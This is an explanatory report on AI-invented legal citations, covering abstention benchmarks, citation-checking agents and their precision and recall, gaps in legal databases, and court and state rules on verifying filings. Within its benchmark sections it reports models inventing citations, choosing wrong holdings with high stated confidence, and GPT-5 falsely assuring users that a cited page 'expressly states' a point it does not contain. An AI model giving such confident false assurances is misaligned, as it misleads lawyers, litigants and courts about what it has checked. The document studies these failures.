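The language models picked a holding in 38 to 86 percent of the questions that had no correct one. Jev did so least often, in 30 percent, but it also abstained on about a quarter of the questions it could have answered. A lawyer using it would spend a good deal of time looking up holdings that the model had already been given.

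Accuracy on the original questions, which always include the right holding, did little to predict this. pplx-decider and Gemini tied at about 88 percent on those questions, but when the right holding was missing, pplx-decider picked a wrong one much more often than Gemini did. Gemini chose a wrong holding in about 10 percent of the questions that included the right one and 38 percent of those that did not. Questions without a right holding made up less than a third of the test but produced nearly two thirds of Gemini's wrong citations.

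In a pilot with 1,000 questions, Demir had GPT-6 Luna state its confidence in each answer. The model chose a holding in 60 percent of the questions that had no right one, and its stated confidence in those choices averaged 91 percent. Discarding every answer below 90 percent confidence removed many of the wrong choices. But a user could only find a cutoff that works by testing the model on questions with known answers, which few law firms and no self-represented litigants will do.

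Decision models make this easier because their probabilities are more informative, and a user can raise or lower the threshold for abstaining. They can also check another model's work, as pplx-decider did in the pairing that halved Gemini's wrong citations. Adding it raised the cost by only about 1 percent and barely changed the share of correct answers. Reducing wrong citations much further requires referring many questions to a person. If a wrong citation counts as ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the best arrangement for most pairs of models refers more than half of the questions, and wrong citations fall to about 2 percent or less.

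These results probably understate what the best current systems can do. Most of the language models were small, inexpensive versions, and Demir ran them at the lowest reasoning setting above none. More reasoning might help, although Demir cites earlier work in which training models to reason sometimes made them worse at abstaining. The models also saw only the passage that cited the case, not the case itself, so the test doesn't show how a research agent would do after opening the opinion. Authority can also be missing because the right case comes from another state or because a later court overruled it.

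### Answering with no sources at all

When a chatbot is used without search, the reliability of its answers depends on what the model retained from training and whether it declines to answer. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested 21 models without search in May 2026. It turned 1,000 real US opinions into questions a lawyer might ask, and scored how well each model's citations matched those in the original opinion. One question described a passenger in a New Jersey car that police had searched without a warrant, and asked which cases would support a claim that the search was illegal.

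Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, with 6.8 out of 100. SaulLM-54B, a specialized legal model, scored 3.8, so training on legal text did not solve the problem.

The scores look worse than they are because the test measures how well a model can reproduce from memory the cases one court cited, which is harder than finding adequate support for an argument. The New Jersey opinion cites more than a dozen cases, and a model that answered with five others, all real and relevant, would score zero. The length limit on answers may also have lowered the scores, and the models were older or smaller than today's best.

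Chen and colleagues counted how many low-scoring answers to this and two related tasks named a specific case or citation instead of expressing uncertainty. The share was above 94 percent for 20 of the 21 models and 89 percent for the other, gpt-5-mini. Some of those cases will have been real and useful, but the models are unlikely to have had good grounds for an answer nearly every time.

Chen and colleagues then added an instruction not to guess at uncertain citations, and tested it on three small, openly available models. With Llama-3.1-8B, the share of poor answers that named a case fell from 100 to 63 percent. With Qwen3-14B it fell from 90 to 70 percent, and with Mistral-7B it hardly changed. Correct citations stayed close to zero throughout. Telling a chatbot not to guess is worth the few seconds it takes, because a missing citation does less harm than a false one. But the instruction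 adds no knowledge of the law, and at least with these models it often fails to stop the guessing.

### A real case, read too generously

Retrieval is most effective at preventing citations to cases that do not exist, and abstention at preventing poor answers to questions for which the system has no good one. Both are less effective when the system finds a real case on the right subject but overstates what it decided.

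Westlaw's tool misstated *Bragg v. Linden Research*, a dispute about the online world Second Life. Its answer was that the court had recognized participants' full ownership of the intellectual property in the digital content they create, a holding that a lawyer for a Second Life user would have welcomed. The case was real and relevant, and the opinion did mention these rights, but the court was only describing an announcement by Linden, the company that runs Second Life, that it would recognize them.

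More retrieval would not have helped, because the system had already retrieved the right passage. Abstention would have helped only if the model had assigned the answer a low probability, which is unlikely when the passage and the claim have nearly the same wording. A second model might have caught the mistake, but it would have been given the same passage, and different models often make the same errors.

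Demir's test makes the problem look simpler than it is, because each of its options either is the holding or is not. In a brief, a case can support a point fully, partly, by analogy or hardly at all, and lawyers may argue for a broad reading as long as they describe the case accurately. A system that abstained whenever an argument needed a broad reading of a precedent would be useless for much of litigation. In *Bragg*, the useful answer was that Linden had promised to recognize users' rights and that the court had mentioned the promise without endorsing it. That answer gives the lawyer a weaker argument, but one that holds up when opposing counsel reads the opinion.

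## Software that checks citations

A citation checker is software that takes a finished brief and reports which citations look wrong, so a lawyer can look for overstated holdings and other errors before opposing counsel does. It extracts the citations, looks each one up in a database, compares the case names, searches the opinion for any quoted words, and assesses whether the case supports the sentence that cites it. Ordinary code can do most of this, but the last step takes legal judgment, so developers usually give it to a language model. ABA Journal describes one commercial product, BriefCatch RealityCheck, that combines a database lookup with AI analysis.

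### How a checker works through a brief

Software can easily extract full citations because their format is rigid. Lissner (2024) introduced a free service from Free Law Project, the nonprofit that runs CourtListener. The version for developers finds the citations in about 50 pages of text at a time. The public web page looks up only the first citation in a pasted passage, as Hicks explains.

Lawyers usually cite a case in full once and then use short forms, such as "id." for the source just cited or "supra" for an earlier one. According to Free Law Project's documentation, the developer service does not look up these short forms or citations to statutes and law journals. Unless a developer adds other software, the service leaves some of the citations in a typical brief unchecked.

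A citation checker must allow some variation when it compares case names. A brief may cite "FOP Lodge No. 89" where the database has "Fraternal Order of Police Lodge No. 89". A strict comparison would flag this as an error, while a loose one might accept a different case with a similar name. LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI* (2025) describes a commercial checker that uses an 80 percent threshold for similarity matching. A quotation search must also allow some variation, because lawyers may alter a quotation if they mark the change with brackets or ellipses.

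Checking a single citation can take several steps, as in one example from the Princeton study by Liu and colleagues. A brief cited "*Mohawk*, 130 S. Ct. at 608-09" to argue that an immediate appeal would not "swallow the final judgment rule" or impose significant "institutional costs". That rule normally makes parties wait until a case ends before they appeal. An agent running on GPT-5 looked up page 608 and found nothing, because the case starts on page 599. It then looked up page 599, opened the opinion and found both quotations.

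The agent could not confirm the pincite because the free copy of *Mohawk* had no page numbers from that reporter. Near the end of its 30 permitted steps, it found a court committee's document online that placed "institutional costs" on page 608 and the other phrase on page 605. It left the pincite unresolved and did not flag it. Someone with Westlaw could probably have settled the question in a minute or two.

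### The Princeton benchmark

Liu and colleagues assembled 1,300 short excerpts for testing checkers and ran the test on 390 of them. A thousand of the excerpts came from the pre-ChatGPT appeal briefs, and the researchers planted errors in half of these. They invented citations, swapped names and references between cases, moved pincites to an earlier page of the same opinion, replaced a word or two of a quotation with synonyms, and rewrote holdings to make them wrong. The other 300 were the model-written holdings they had checked on Westlaw. The full set has 4,499 citations and 1,107 errors.

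The researchers ran five models as agents. Each agent kept a list of the citations, quotations and holdings in an excerpt, marked each one as correct, false or pending, and updated the list after every step. The agents could search CourtListener and the web, open opinions and search their text. The researchers also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.8 with access to CourtListener and the web.

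Recall is the share of real errors that a checker finds, and precision is the share of its flags that are real errors. These results cover four of the six systems and break down recall by type of error.

| | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 40.8% | 76.1% | 16.9% | 12.0% |
| Recall, all errors | 84.4% | 62.8% | 66.9% | 41.1% |
| Non-existent citation | 100% | 93.5% | 100% | 58.1% |
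| Mismatched name and reference | 100% | 83.8% | 100% | 49.1% |
| Wrong pincite | 52.8% | 3.6% | 18.9% | 18.9% |
| Altered quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% | 78.6% | 31.0% |
| Misrepresented content | 83.2% | 66.4% | 60.3% | 45.8% |

GPT-5 was released in August 2025 and Opus 4.8 in 2026, and their developers have both released newer models since. The two also ran in different software with different instructions, so the gap in their results reflects the setup as well as the models.

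For every 100 errors in the test, GPT-5 caught about 84 and raised about 122 false alarms, while Claude Code caught about 63 and raised about 20. GPT-5 therefore caught about 22 more errors but raised about 100 more false alarms, so on this test it is the better choice only if missing an error is at least five times as bad as following up a false alarm.

Access to a database improved recall but not always precision. GPT-5 did better on both measures with tools than without them, when it found 58.2 percent of the errors with 36.9 percent precision. Gemini 2.5 Flash's recall rose from 43.5 to 66.9 percent with tools, but its precision fell from 25.3 to 16.9 percent, probably in part because it often treated a failed lookup as a sign that the case was invented.

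Liu and colleagues also examined why the GPT-5 agent missed errors. In 36.7 percent of the misses they studied, it had run out of steps. It averaged about 15 steps per excerpt but reached the limit of 30 in 29.5 percent of excerpts, partly because it looked up some citations more than once. It did this in about 40 percent of excerpts, mainly after a search had failed. Another 30.6 percent of the misses came from mistakes such as stopping before it had checked every citation or giving its answer in the wrong format.

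Better software could probably fix many of these problems, but long briefs would make them worse. The excerpts averaged three to four citations, so GPT-5 used four or five steps per citation. At that rate, a brief with 200 citations would take about 900 steps.

The perfect scores on non-existent citations probably overstate the software's accuracy. To ensure these citations were false, the researchers placed them in reporters that do not exist, such as "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183". Fake citations in actual cases tend to look more plausible. *Varghese*, for example, was supposedly in the *Federal Reporter*, which does exist. A lookup for it would also have failed, but the software would then have had to determine whether the case was invented or just missing from the database.

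The blog post *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, attributes GPT-5's poor results on pincites to a lack of access to page numbers, not to the model's ability. Access is clearly part of the problem, but only about a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, while GPT-5 missed nearly half of the wrong pincites.

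### Whether a case supports a claim

Models miss many wrong page numbers in legal citations, even when they are given the text of the cited page. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, 14 model configurations received a passage from a court opinion or brief along with that text. They caught 93 to 100 percent of the errors when the citation led to an unrelated case. When only the page number was wrong, they caught 37 to 61 percent in court opinions and 52 to 83 percent in briefs.

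One altered citation attributed the words "statements must be analyzed in context" to page 371 of a decision about a Trump casino in Atlantic City, but that page is about competition between casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supplied a supporting passage that does not appear on the page. For about two thirds of the wrong-page errors it missed, GPT-5 gave a similar false assurance that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" the point. A lawyer who reads only the checker's explanation could easily become more confident in a bad citation.

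GPT-5 wrongly accepted some citations that included quotations, and in 92 percent of these the quoted words were not on the cited page. A simple text search would have exposed most of these errors, so developers would do better to check quotations with ordinary code and use the model only for questions that code cannot answer.

Stricter instructions helped, but they also produced more false alarms. When instructed to look for the quoted words and not to accept a page just because it was on the right topic, GPT-5 caught 68.8 percent of wrong pages in court opinions, up from 55.5 percent. The share of good citations it flagged rose from 11.6 to 16.9 percent.

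Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave seven models a whole decision, rather than one page, and asked whether it supported a short claim. Their benchmark, PARCEL, has 3,396 claims based on 85 recent decisions of New York's highest court. The claims are written like the parentheticals lawyers put after citations. The decisions support a quarter of the claims, contradict half and do not address the rest.

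Gemini 3 Flash did best, classifying 97 percent of the claims correctly, and Llama 3.3 70B did worst, with 81 percent. Together, the models wrongly accepted 4.3 percent of the contradicted claims and 15.4 percent of the claims that the decision did not address. Llama accepted nearly half of the unaddressed claims. The hardest claims mentioned a precedent that the decision never cited, and the models classified only 72 percent of those correctly on average.

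A model can probably detect a claim that the cited opinion contradicts more easily than one it doesn't address, because it can find the particular passage that conflicts with the claim. To establish that an opinion doesn't address a claim, the model has to read the whole opinion. Real briefs also make claims that the cited opinions don't support, as in *Jakes v. Youngblood*.

Models also filled gaps in a decision with legal information from their training. One claim described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision identified the statute that makes this a crime only by number, yet models often marked the claim as supported. A judge would probably not object to that description, but a checker that fills gaps this way could also approve a correct statement of law cited to a case that doesn't address it.

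The 97 percent score deserves some caution. Demir and Canbaz used Gemini 3 Flash to collect sample parentheticals from real briefs and apparently to write the claims as well, which may have given the model an advantage in the test. They also designed the claims to be clearly right or wrong, like many of those in the Princeton test.

Demir and Canbaz suggest combining several models, for example by majority vote, because only eight claims were misclassified by all seven. But at least four of the seven models misclassified each of 158 claims (4.7 percent). Gemini 3 Flash alone got about 3 percent wrong, so a simple vote among all seven would probably not have been more accurate.

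### Why most alarms can be false

About a quarter of the citations in the Princeton benchmark contain an error. Liu and colleagues wanted a balanced test and did not try to match the error rate in real filings, which is probably much lower. When errors are rarer, a larger share of a checker's alarms will be false.

Suppose a clerk checks 100 citations, five of which are false, with software that flags 84 percent of false citations and 5 percent of good ones. On average, it flags 4.2 false citations (84 percent of 5) and 4.75 good ones (5 percent of 95), so only about 47 percent of the flagged citations are false. In general, if a share *b* of citations is false, and the software flags a share *r* of the false ones and a share *f* of the good ones, the share of flagged citations that are false is *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

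The 84 percent is close to GPT-5's recall in the Princeton test, but the 5 percent is an assumption, and optimistic for many models. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, models flagged from 4 to 52 percent of good citations. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate but also caught the fewest wrong pages in court opinions.

The precision and recall figures in the Princeton results imply roughly 6 false alarms per 100 good citations for Claude Code and 40 for GPT-5, though one citation can set off several alarms. The table applies these estimates to 100 citations at two lower error rates.

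| Checker | Alarms if 5% are false | Share that are real | Alarms if 1% are false | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed checker | 9 | 47% | 6 | 15% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 9 | 34% | 7 | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 42 | 10% | 40 | 2% |

Following up only nine alarms would still save a clerk a lot of time. At 15 minutes per case, this would take a little over two hours, compared with 25 hours to read all 100 cases. Following up 42 alarms would take more than ten hours, although a clerk with Westlaw could dismiss some in seconds, such as those about real cases that the free database lacks.

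In the first example, the software leaves 91 citations unflagged, and on average 0.8 of them is false. The error rate among unflagged citations is therefore about 0.9 percent, compared with 5 percent among all citations before the check. If errors are independent, a filing with 20 unflagged citations still has about a 16 percent chance that at least one of them is false. The remaining errors will mostly be the kinds software is worst at catching, so the clerk should spend any spare time checking the cases that matter most to the ruling, flagged or not.

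An alarm is a much weaker basis for accusing an opponent. A lawyer who told a judge that all nine flagged citations were false would be wrong about more than half of them. Before accusing anyone, the lawyer needs to look up and read each case. The lawyer should also say exactly what is wrong, because claiming that a case does not exist is far more serious than claiming that it gives weak support.

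### When a real case is missing from the database

Many false alarms come from gaps in the database. The appeal briefs that Liu and colleagues collected contained 27,949 different citations, and CourtListener had no match for 2,854 of them, about one in ten. Most of the missing ones used Westlaw or Lexis numbers. The test included 132 good citations that CourtListener could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9 percent of these as false, GPT-5 flagged 25.0 percent, and Claude Code flagged about 11 percent.

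The better agents checked other sources before judging a citation. When GPT-5 could not find *Walters v. Benedict College*, 2006 WL 644442, in CourtListener, it searched the web, found a federal court document that cited the case under the same number, and accepted the citation. Claude Code instead tried to find the opinion. Finding the opinion can confirm that a case exists, but it doesn't verify the Westlaw number, so this method might miss an error like the one in *Bevins v. Colgate-Palmolive*, where a lawyer gave a real Pennsylvania decision another case's Westlaw number.

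The benchmark does not penalize a checker for trusting citations that CourtListener lacks. The researchers left these citations unaltered, so an agent could accept all of them without missing a planted error. In real filings, some citations missing from a free database will be invented. The most accurate report for a missing citation is "not found", with a note to check it in a larger database.

Checking citations is hard for people who cannot afford a commercial legal research service. US judicial opinions are in the public domain, but no single free service has them all. PACER, the federal courts' official records system, charges by the page, and Liu and colleagues report that commercial services can charge up to $100 for a search. The official page numbers come from commercial publishers' editions, so free copies often lack them.

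Paid checkers can fill some of the gaps. According to LawNext's *Clearbrief Launches Cite Check Report* (2025), Clearbrief matches Westlaw numbers to cases in other commercial databases. If it still cannot display a case, the user can upload a copy. A law firm with a Westlaw subscription can do this easily, but a self-represented litigant may have no copy to upload.

It is much easier for a person to check whether a case exists in Canada. CanLII, a nonprofit maintained by the country's law societies, provides free access to judgments from all Canadian courts, with generally complete coverage after 2001. The Human Rights Tribunal of Ontario said in a 2025 decision that checking whether AI-cited cases exist takes only "a simple search on CanLII". That is a reasonable claim in Canada, but American courts cannot assume that people without lawyers can check citations so easily. CanLII did not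 allow access by AI agents when Liu and colleagues wrote their blog post, however, so free citation checkers could not use it.

### False cases inside Westlaw and Lexis

Commercial databases can also contain text from cases that do not exist. In June 2023, Westlaw and Lexis briefly included text from *Varghese*, a fake case. UNC Law Library reports that links in the text led to other fake cases, and that both companies added disclaimers when they replaced the text with an image.

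Westlaw and Lexis now both put warnings on court decisions that discuss unverifiable citations. Westlaw describes them as "unverified citations, likely generated by AI tools used by a party or counsel", and explains that they are not attributable to the court. In June 2026, Lexis was introducing a notice about "unverifiable citations that may be invalid", marked with a pink triangle. It also planned to let readers jump to the first suspect citation and see what kind of error it was.

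The false citations stay in the text of the decision, without links. Both services have occasionally mistakenly linked a fake case to the real one with the same reference. Lexis designed its new system partly to prevent this.

On June 5, 2026, 889 decisions on Lexis and 797 on Westlaw carried a warning. Charlotin's database listed 1,058 US cases at about the same time. The three may use different criteria, but the gap is a reason not to treat the lack of a warning as proof that every citation in a decision is real.

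Software needs to take account of these labels because a false case appears in real court records once a court has written about it. In 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, cited *Varghese* in *Fletcher v. Experian* as an example of the danger of false citations. GPT-5 accepted *Walters* because another court document cited it. A checker using the same method could find *Varghese* cited in *Fletcher* and wrongly report it as real, unless it also read the warning or the surrounding text.

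### Checking filings as they reach the court

Liu and colleagues propose that courts screen citations automatically at or before filing. They point to a related project in Los Angeles County, where a collaboration with Stanford introduced AI tools that look for defects in default judgments, which courts can enter when a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit. *A legal practitioner's guide to AI & hallucinations*, from the National Center for State Courts (NCSC), recommends using multiple AI tools or built-in system checks, and verifying more carefully when the risk is higher.

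Courts might use Mellea-LRC, an open-source tool, to check citations. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) describes how two master's students built it using software from IBM. The tool extracts case citations, checks that they are real, and then checks whether they support the text. The team tried it on 26 public court filings that contained false citations, and it took about eight minutes per document. The underlying software can work with models small enough to run on a laptop, which could keep costs low. But the announcement doesn't report recall or precision, so it gives courts little basis for deciding whether to rely on the tool.

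False alarms would be a bigger problem for a court that screened every filing, because many filings have no false citations. If a checker wrongly flags 5 percent of good citations and its mistakes are independent, a filing with 20 good citations has a 64 percent chance of triggering at least one alarm. Automatic rejection would therefore be unfair. The court would do better to show the filer the flagged citations and allow time to correct or explain them, which could also save the opponent and the judge some work.

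*Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations and What Could* (Walter, 2026) proposes that parties submit the cases they cite along with the brief, so that software can review them at filing. This would help where a database has gaps, because the checker would have the text of every cited opinion. Some signers might also notice that a case does not exist when they try to find a copy.

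The lawyers in *Mata* filed invented opinions, so a submitted copy does not prove that a decision is real. Software would still have to compare each copy with an independent source. Requiring copies would also be hardest on litigants without Westlaw or Lexis, who may be unable to get a copy of a real decision. If its license allows automated searches, a court with its own subscription could avoid this by looking up the citations itself and asking for copies only of the cases it cannot find.

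## Verification by the lawyer or litigant who signs

The person who signs a court filing is already responsible for checking it. The argument that courts need no other safeguard, such as software that screens filings, has four premises: signers know that AI makes mistakes, they have the means to check its work, they will check before filing, and courts punish them if they don't. The third premise is the weakest for lawyers, and all four are doubtful for people without lawyers.

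### What a signature promises

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11 applies to any lawyer or self-represented litigant who signs or presents a paper in a federal trial court. The signer certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that the paper's legal contentions have support in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. An opponent who seeks sanctions must first give the signer 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper. A sanction may not exceed what is needed to deter a repeat.

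The rule doesn't specify what a reasonable inquiry involves. In a comment on California's proposed ethics rules, the legal AI company Midpage quotes a demanding interpretation under which lawyers must "read, and thereby confirm the existence and validity of," the authorities they rely on. Under that interpretation, looking up the citations without reading the authorities is not enough.

Rule 11 also refers to contentions, not citations, and a correct contention can come with a false citation. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) listed 16 invented quotations from a brief filed in the Fifth Circuit. One of them, attributed to an earlier case, correctly stated that due process requires notice and a hearing before sanctions. The Fifth Circuit had just set aside the sanctions at issue in the appeal, partly because the sanctioned lawyer needed a better chance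 to defend himself.

Lawyers also owe the court a duty of candor. The American Bar Association's Model Rules, which most states follow in some form, forbid a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of law to a court. They also require lawyers to disclose controlling authority that they know to be directly against their client, if the opponent has not done so. The disclosure requirement is one of the few rules that deal with omissions. But both duties depend on what the lawyer knows, and a lawyer who never checked the law can truthfully deny knowing that a statement was false or that an adverse authority existed.

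The ABA's Formal Opinion 512 partly closes this gap. It advises lawyers to review AI output before filing it and to correct misstatements, omissions of controlling authority and misleading arguments. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would go further and make verification part of the duty of candor. Lawyers would have to ensure that no authority is "fabricated, misstated, or taken out of context". The state's supreme court would have to adopt the change before it could take effect.

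The leading English decision is *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (June 2025), in which the High Court heard two cases together. In one, a homelessness case, a barrister had cited five decisions that did not exist. In the other, a claim for about £89 million, a solicitor had relied on the client's legal research, and 18 of the 45 cited cases were invented. The judges held that lawyers have a professional duty to check AI research against authoritative sources before using it, even if someone else did the research.

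The High Court's powers range from a public reprimand to contempt proceedings and a referral to the police. The judges referred the lawyers to their regulators. They found that the barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings but did not start any, partly because she was very junior and there were questions about her supervision. They also concluded that guidance alone was not enough, and called on heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical steps.

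### What lawyers know, and what they can check

By 2026, a lawyer could hardly claim to be unaware that chatbots invent cases. Elrod wrote that if ignorance of the risk was ever an excuse, it "is certainly no longer so". But lawyers who distrust ChatGPT may still trust a product from the company that runs their legal database.

That seems to have happened in the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026). Steven Howe, a court-appointed lawyer with 40 years in practice, was appealing a drug offender's sentence. His staff uploaded trial court documents to Westlaw's CoCounsel, which produced a first draft, and he then worked on it for six hours. The judges became suspicious when they saw the brief's file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results".

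The brief included three quotations that the judges could not find anywhere. It also stated that their court had reversed a longer sentence in *United States v. Washington*, when the court had upheld it. It stated that there was no evidence in *United States v. Anthony* that the defendant had supervised anyone, although the defendant had conceded being a supervisor.

Howe admitted that the errors came from CoCounsel and that he had not checked its draft properly. He said he was unfamiliar with the software and had never used it this way for an appeal. The Sixth Circuit replied that lawyers must understand how a tool can go wrong before using it, even one from a "trusted" provider. The rule is fair, but it also implies that some lawyers don't yet know the risk.

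Lawyers have less trouble getting the means to check, at least for quotations and holdings. Searching the two opinions for the words Howe quoted would have taken a few minutes. In *Fletcher*, the Fifth Circuit found free CourtListener pages for every case that the brief misquoted. It listed as an error the brief's claim that *Lewis v. Brown & Root* had reversed a sanctions award. Reading the end of that opinion would have shown that the court affirmed the award.

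### Why a lawyer might not check

Howe spent six hours on the work, so lack of time probably does not fully explain his mistake. Someone editing a draft looks for weak arguments and clumsy sentences, and has no reason to stop at an invented quotation that fits the argument. But lawyers who have been caught have an obvious interest in how they explain themselves to a judge, so their accounts are weak evidence about why lawyers in general skip the check.

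Research on automation in other fields suggests a more general reason why lawyers fail to check AI output carefully. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed studies of people who worked with automated systems. Both experts and novices relied too heavily on imperfect decision aids, and training or instructions did not prevent this. Complacency was most common when people had to divide their attention among several tasks, as people in most law offices do. If lawyers behave the same way, telling them to check will have a limited effect. The problem could also get worse as the tools improve, since a lawyer who finds nothing wrong in 20 briefs will probably check the next one less carefully.

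Experiments with legal work show why people use these tools despite their errors. In an early trial by Jonathan Choi, Amy Monahan and Daniel Schwarcz, law students worked much faster with GPT-4, but their work was only slightly and inconsistently better. A larger trial by Schwarcz and other colleagues, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), randomly assigned upper-level law students to complete six legal tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview, with Vincent AI (a legal product that retrieves sources), or without AI.

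Both o1-preview and Vincent AI improved the quality of the students' work. They also raised productivity, which combines quality and speed, in five of the six tasks. The significant productivity gains ranged from 34 to 140 percent with o1-preview and from 38 to 115 percent with Vincent AI. Students who used Vincent AI submitted about as many hallucinations as those without AI, while the o1-preview group submitted more. At least some students in that group therefore failed to catch the model's hallucinations before submitting their work.

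The trial is limited evidence about signers. Practicing lawyers may check more carefully than the students, who had no client, license or judge to worry about, but they may also have less time and more confidence in their ability to spot a mistake. The models tested are also old now. A better test would give practicing lawyers AI drafts with planted errors and a realistic deadline, then record which authorities they opened. It could also vary the wording of what the lawyers had to sign, to see whether some versions lead to more checking.

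Lawyers may also skip the check because they think somebody else has done it. In many US federal courts, an out-of-state lawyer has to work with local counsel, who is admitted there and may file a brief that others wrote. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had violated professional conduct rules over AI-generated authorities. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them but not on local counsel, who had said that he received the brief at the last minute and had taken responsibility for its errors.

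It seems fair to punish the people who created the problem more severely, and leniency encourages lawyers to own up. But a lawyer who receives a brief an hour before the deadline is the last person who can stop it from being filed. If courts excuse that lawyer too readily, nobody has much reason to insist on receiving the draft earlier. In *Farris*, the Sixth Circuit took a stricter view of delegation within a law office, holding that Howe, as the attorney of record, could not leave supervision of the AI's work to his staff.

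### Duties, certifications and disclosures

Courts that want to go beyond the existing rules have three main options. They can require the signer to verify the authorities cited, to certify that those authorities exist and are accurately cited, or to disclose any use of AI, whether or not the signer checked anything.

The case for relying on the general duty is that it already applies to errors from any source. Midpage argues that no research method is infallible, so lawyers should verify their authorities whether they used AI or an ordinary search. But "reasonable" inquiry is vague, and signers may learn what it means only after they have broken the rule.

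A certification is more specific, and a judge can enforce it without working out whether the signer used AI. It may also prompt some people to check. But it does not guarantee a check, because a signer can treat it as one more standard paragraph. LoDuca signed the *Mata* filing under penalty of perjury without looking up a single case.

Disclosure could help judges decide which filings to examine closely, and it would show how many people use AI. But AI is now part of ordinary research tools. If nine filings in ten disclose its use, a judge who examines only those saves just a tenth of the work. Careless or dishonest signers are also the least likely to disclose. Heather Hersh, who signed the *Fletcher* brief, did not mention AI when the court first asked her to explain the false quotations. She admitted using it only when the judges asked directly, and they did not believe her claim that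 she had used it just to organize her arguments and break up long paragraphs.

The Fifth Circuit once considered a rule that combined these approaches by requiring signers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its output. The court dropped the proposal after several commenters argued that existing rules already covered the problem. In *Fletcher*, it reported that the problem was "getting worse—not better" but still held that the existing rules were adequate. The Tenth Circuit disagreed in November 2026 and now requires human review of any filing that uses AI (Henderson, 2026, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*).

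Three large states have chosen different combinations.

| State | What the signer must do | AI disclosure | Self-represented litigants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida (in force June 15, 2026) | State that authorities "exist and are accurately cited" | Lower courts may not require it | Covered |
| Texas (proposed June 26, 2026) | State that they verified the filing, including that citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated | Not included | Covered |
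| California (signed September 30, 2026) | Personally verify every citation | Required for all documents submitted to the court | Not covered by the new duties |

In *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings*, the Supreme Court of Florida (2026) adopted one statewide certification to replace what it called a "patchwork" of disclosure and certification orders from several of the state's circuits. Signers promise "to the best of" their knowledge that there are good grounds for the document, but their promise about authorities has no such qualification. On a literal reading, even an honest typing error would break that promise, although judges may choose not to impose a sanction. It is less clear whether a lawyer has "accurately cited" a real case if the reference is right but the description of the holding is wrong.

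Texas addresses that question more directly by naming quotations and holdings, and its version for appeals adds citations to the record. Under a comment in the Supreme Court of Texas' *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026), the rule does not govern disputes about the interpretation or persuasiveness of authorities. This protects lawyers who argue for a broad reading of a real case, but it may also protect those who overstate a holding and later call it interpretation. The court expected the rule to take effect on October 1, 2026, but its *Rules Advisories* page still listed only the preliminary approval in early September.

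California has gone furthest, with a duty to verify and a duty to disclose. The law, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), forbids filings from containing any citation that a responsible attorney has not "personally verified", whether or not AI supplied it. An earlier version also required the attorney to have read the cited authority, but legislators removed that requirement, so a lawyer who only looked up the reference could now argue that they had verified it.

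While the bill was pending, ComplexDiscovery's *California lawmakers have days to decide* reported a law firm's concern that signing lawyers could no longer leave citation checks to junior staff, which would raise clients' costs. The concern has some merit, since a junior lawyer who reads every case may well do better than a busy partner. How much merit depends on whether the signer could comply by reviewing the junior lawyer's notes, which the bill's text doesn't address.

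Another objection concerns the rule that attorneys "shall not delegate the practice of law" to generative AI. Erin Fraser, a lawyer who supports the use of AI, pointed out that California courts have never settled what the practice of law includes, so the ban could reach ordinary research and drafting. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) describes a narrower ban on "fully handing over core legal work" to AI. The word "fully" does not appear in the statute, and courts will have to decide how much that omission matters.

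As ComplexDiscovery noticed, the new law also protects clients from fines for unverified citations, but may have removed their protection when a lawyer makes an unwarranted legal argument. The state's signature rule protects clients from fines for violations of "paragraph (2)", which used to cover such arguments. The bill inserted the citation rule as the new paragraph (2) without updating the reference.

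None of the three states requires signers to certify that they looked for contrary authority. Such a certification would be hard to enforce, because no search is ever complete. But signers could at least certify that they ran a search, and they would then face consequences if the certification was dishonest or careless.

### Whether sanctions deter

Penalties vary widely. In *Fletcher*, the Fifth Circuit ordered Hersh to pay $2,500 and wrote that she would probably have received a lighter sanction if she had been more forthcoming. The Tenth Circuit fined Kusmin Amarsingh, a Maryland lawyer pursuing her own claims against Frontier Airlines, $1,000 and notified the state's disciplinary authorities, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* (2026). A California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 in *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025).

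Courts do not always fine lawyers for defective citations. In August 2026 the Fifth Circuit could not find one of a brief's quotations in any opinion and called the brief's case citations "systematically defective". It only warned the lawyer but treated some of the clients' claims as forfeited, although the clients were in no position to check the citations. On the same day, an Arizona appeals court struck an apparently false quotation and declined to impose sanctions. Neither court attributed the errors to AI.

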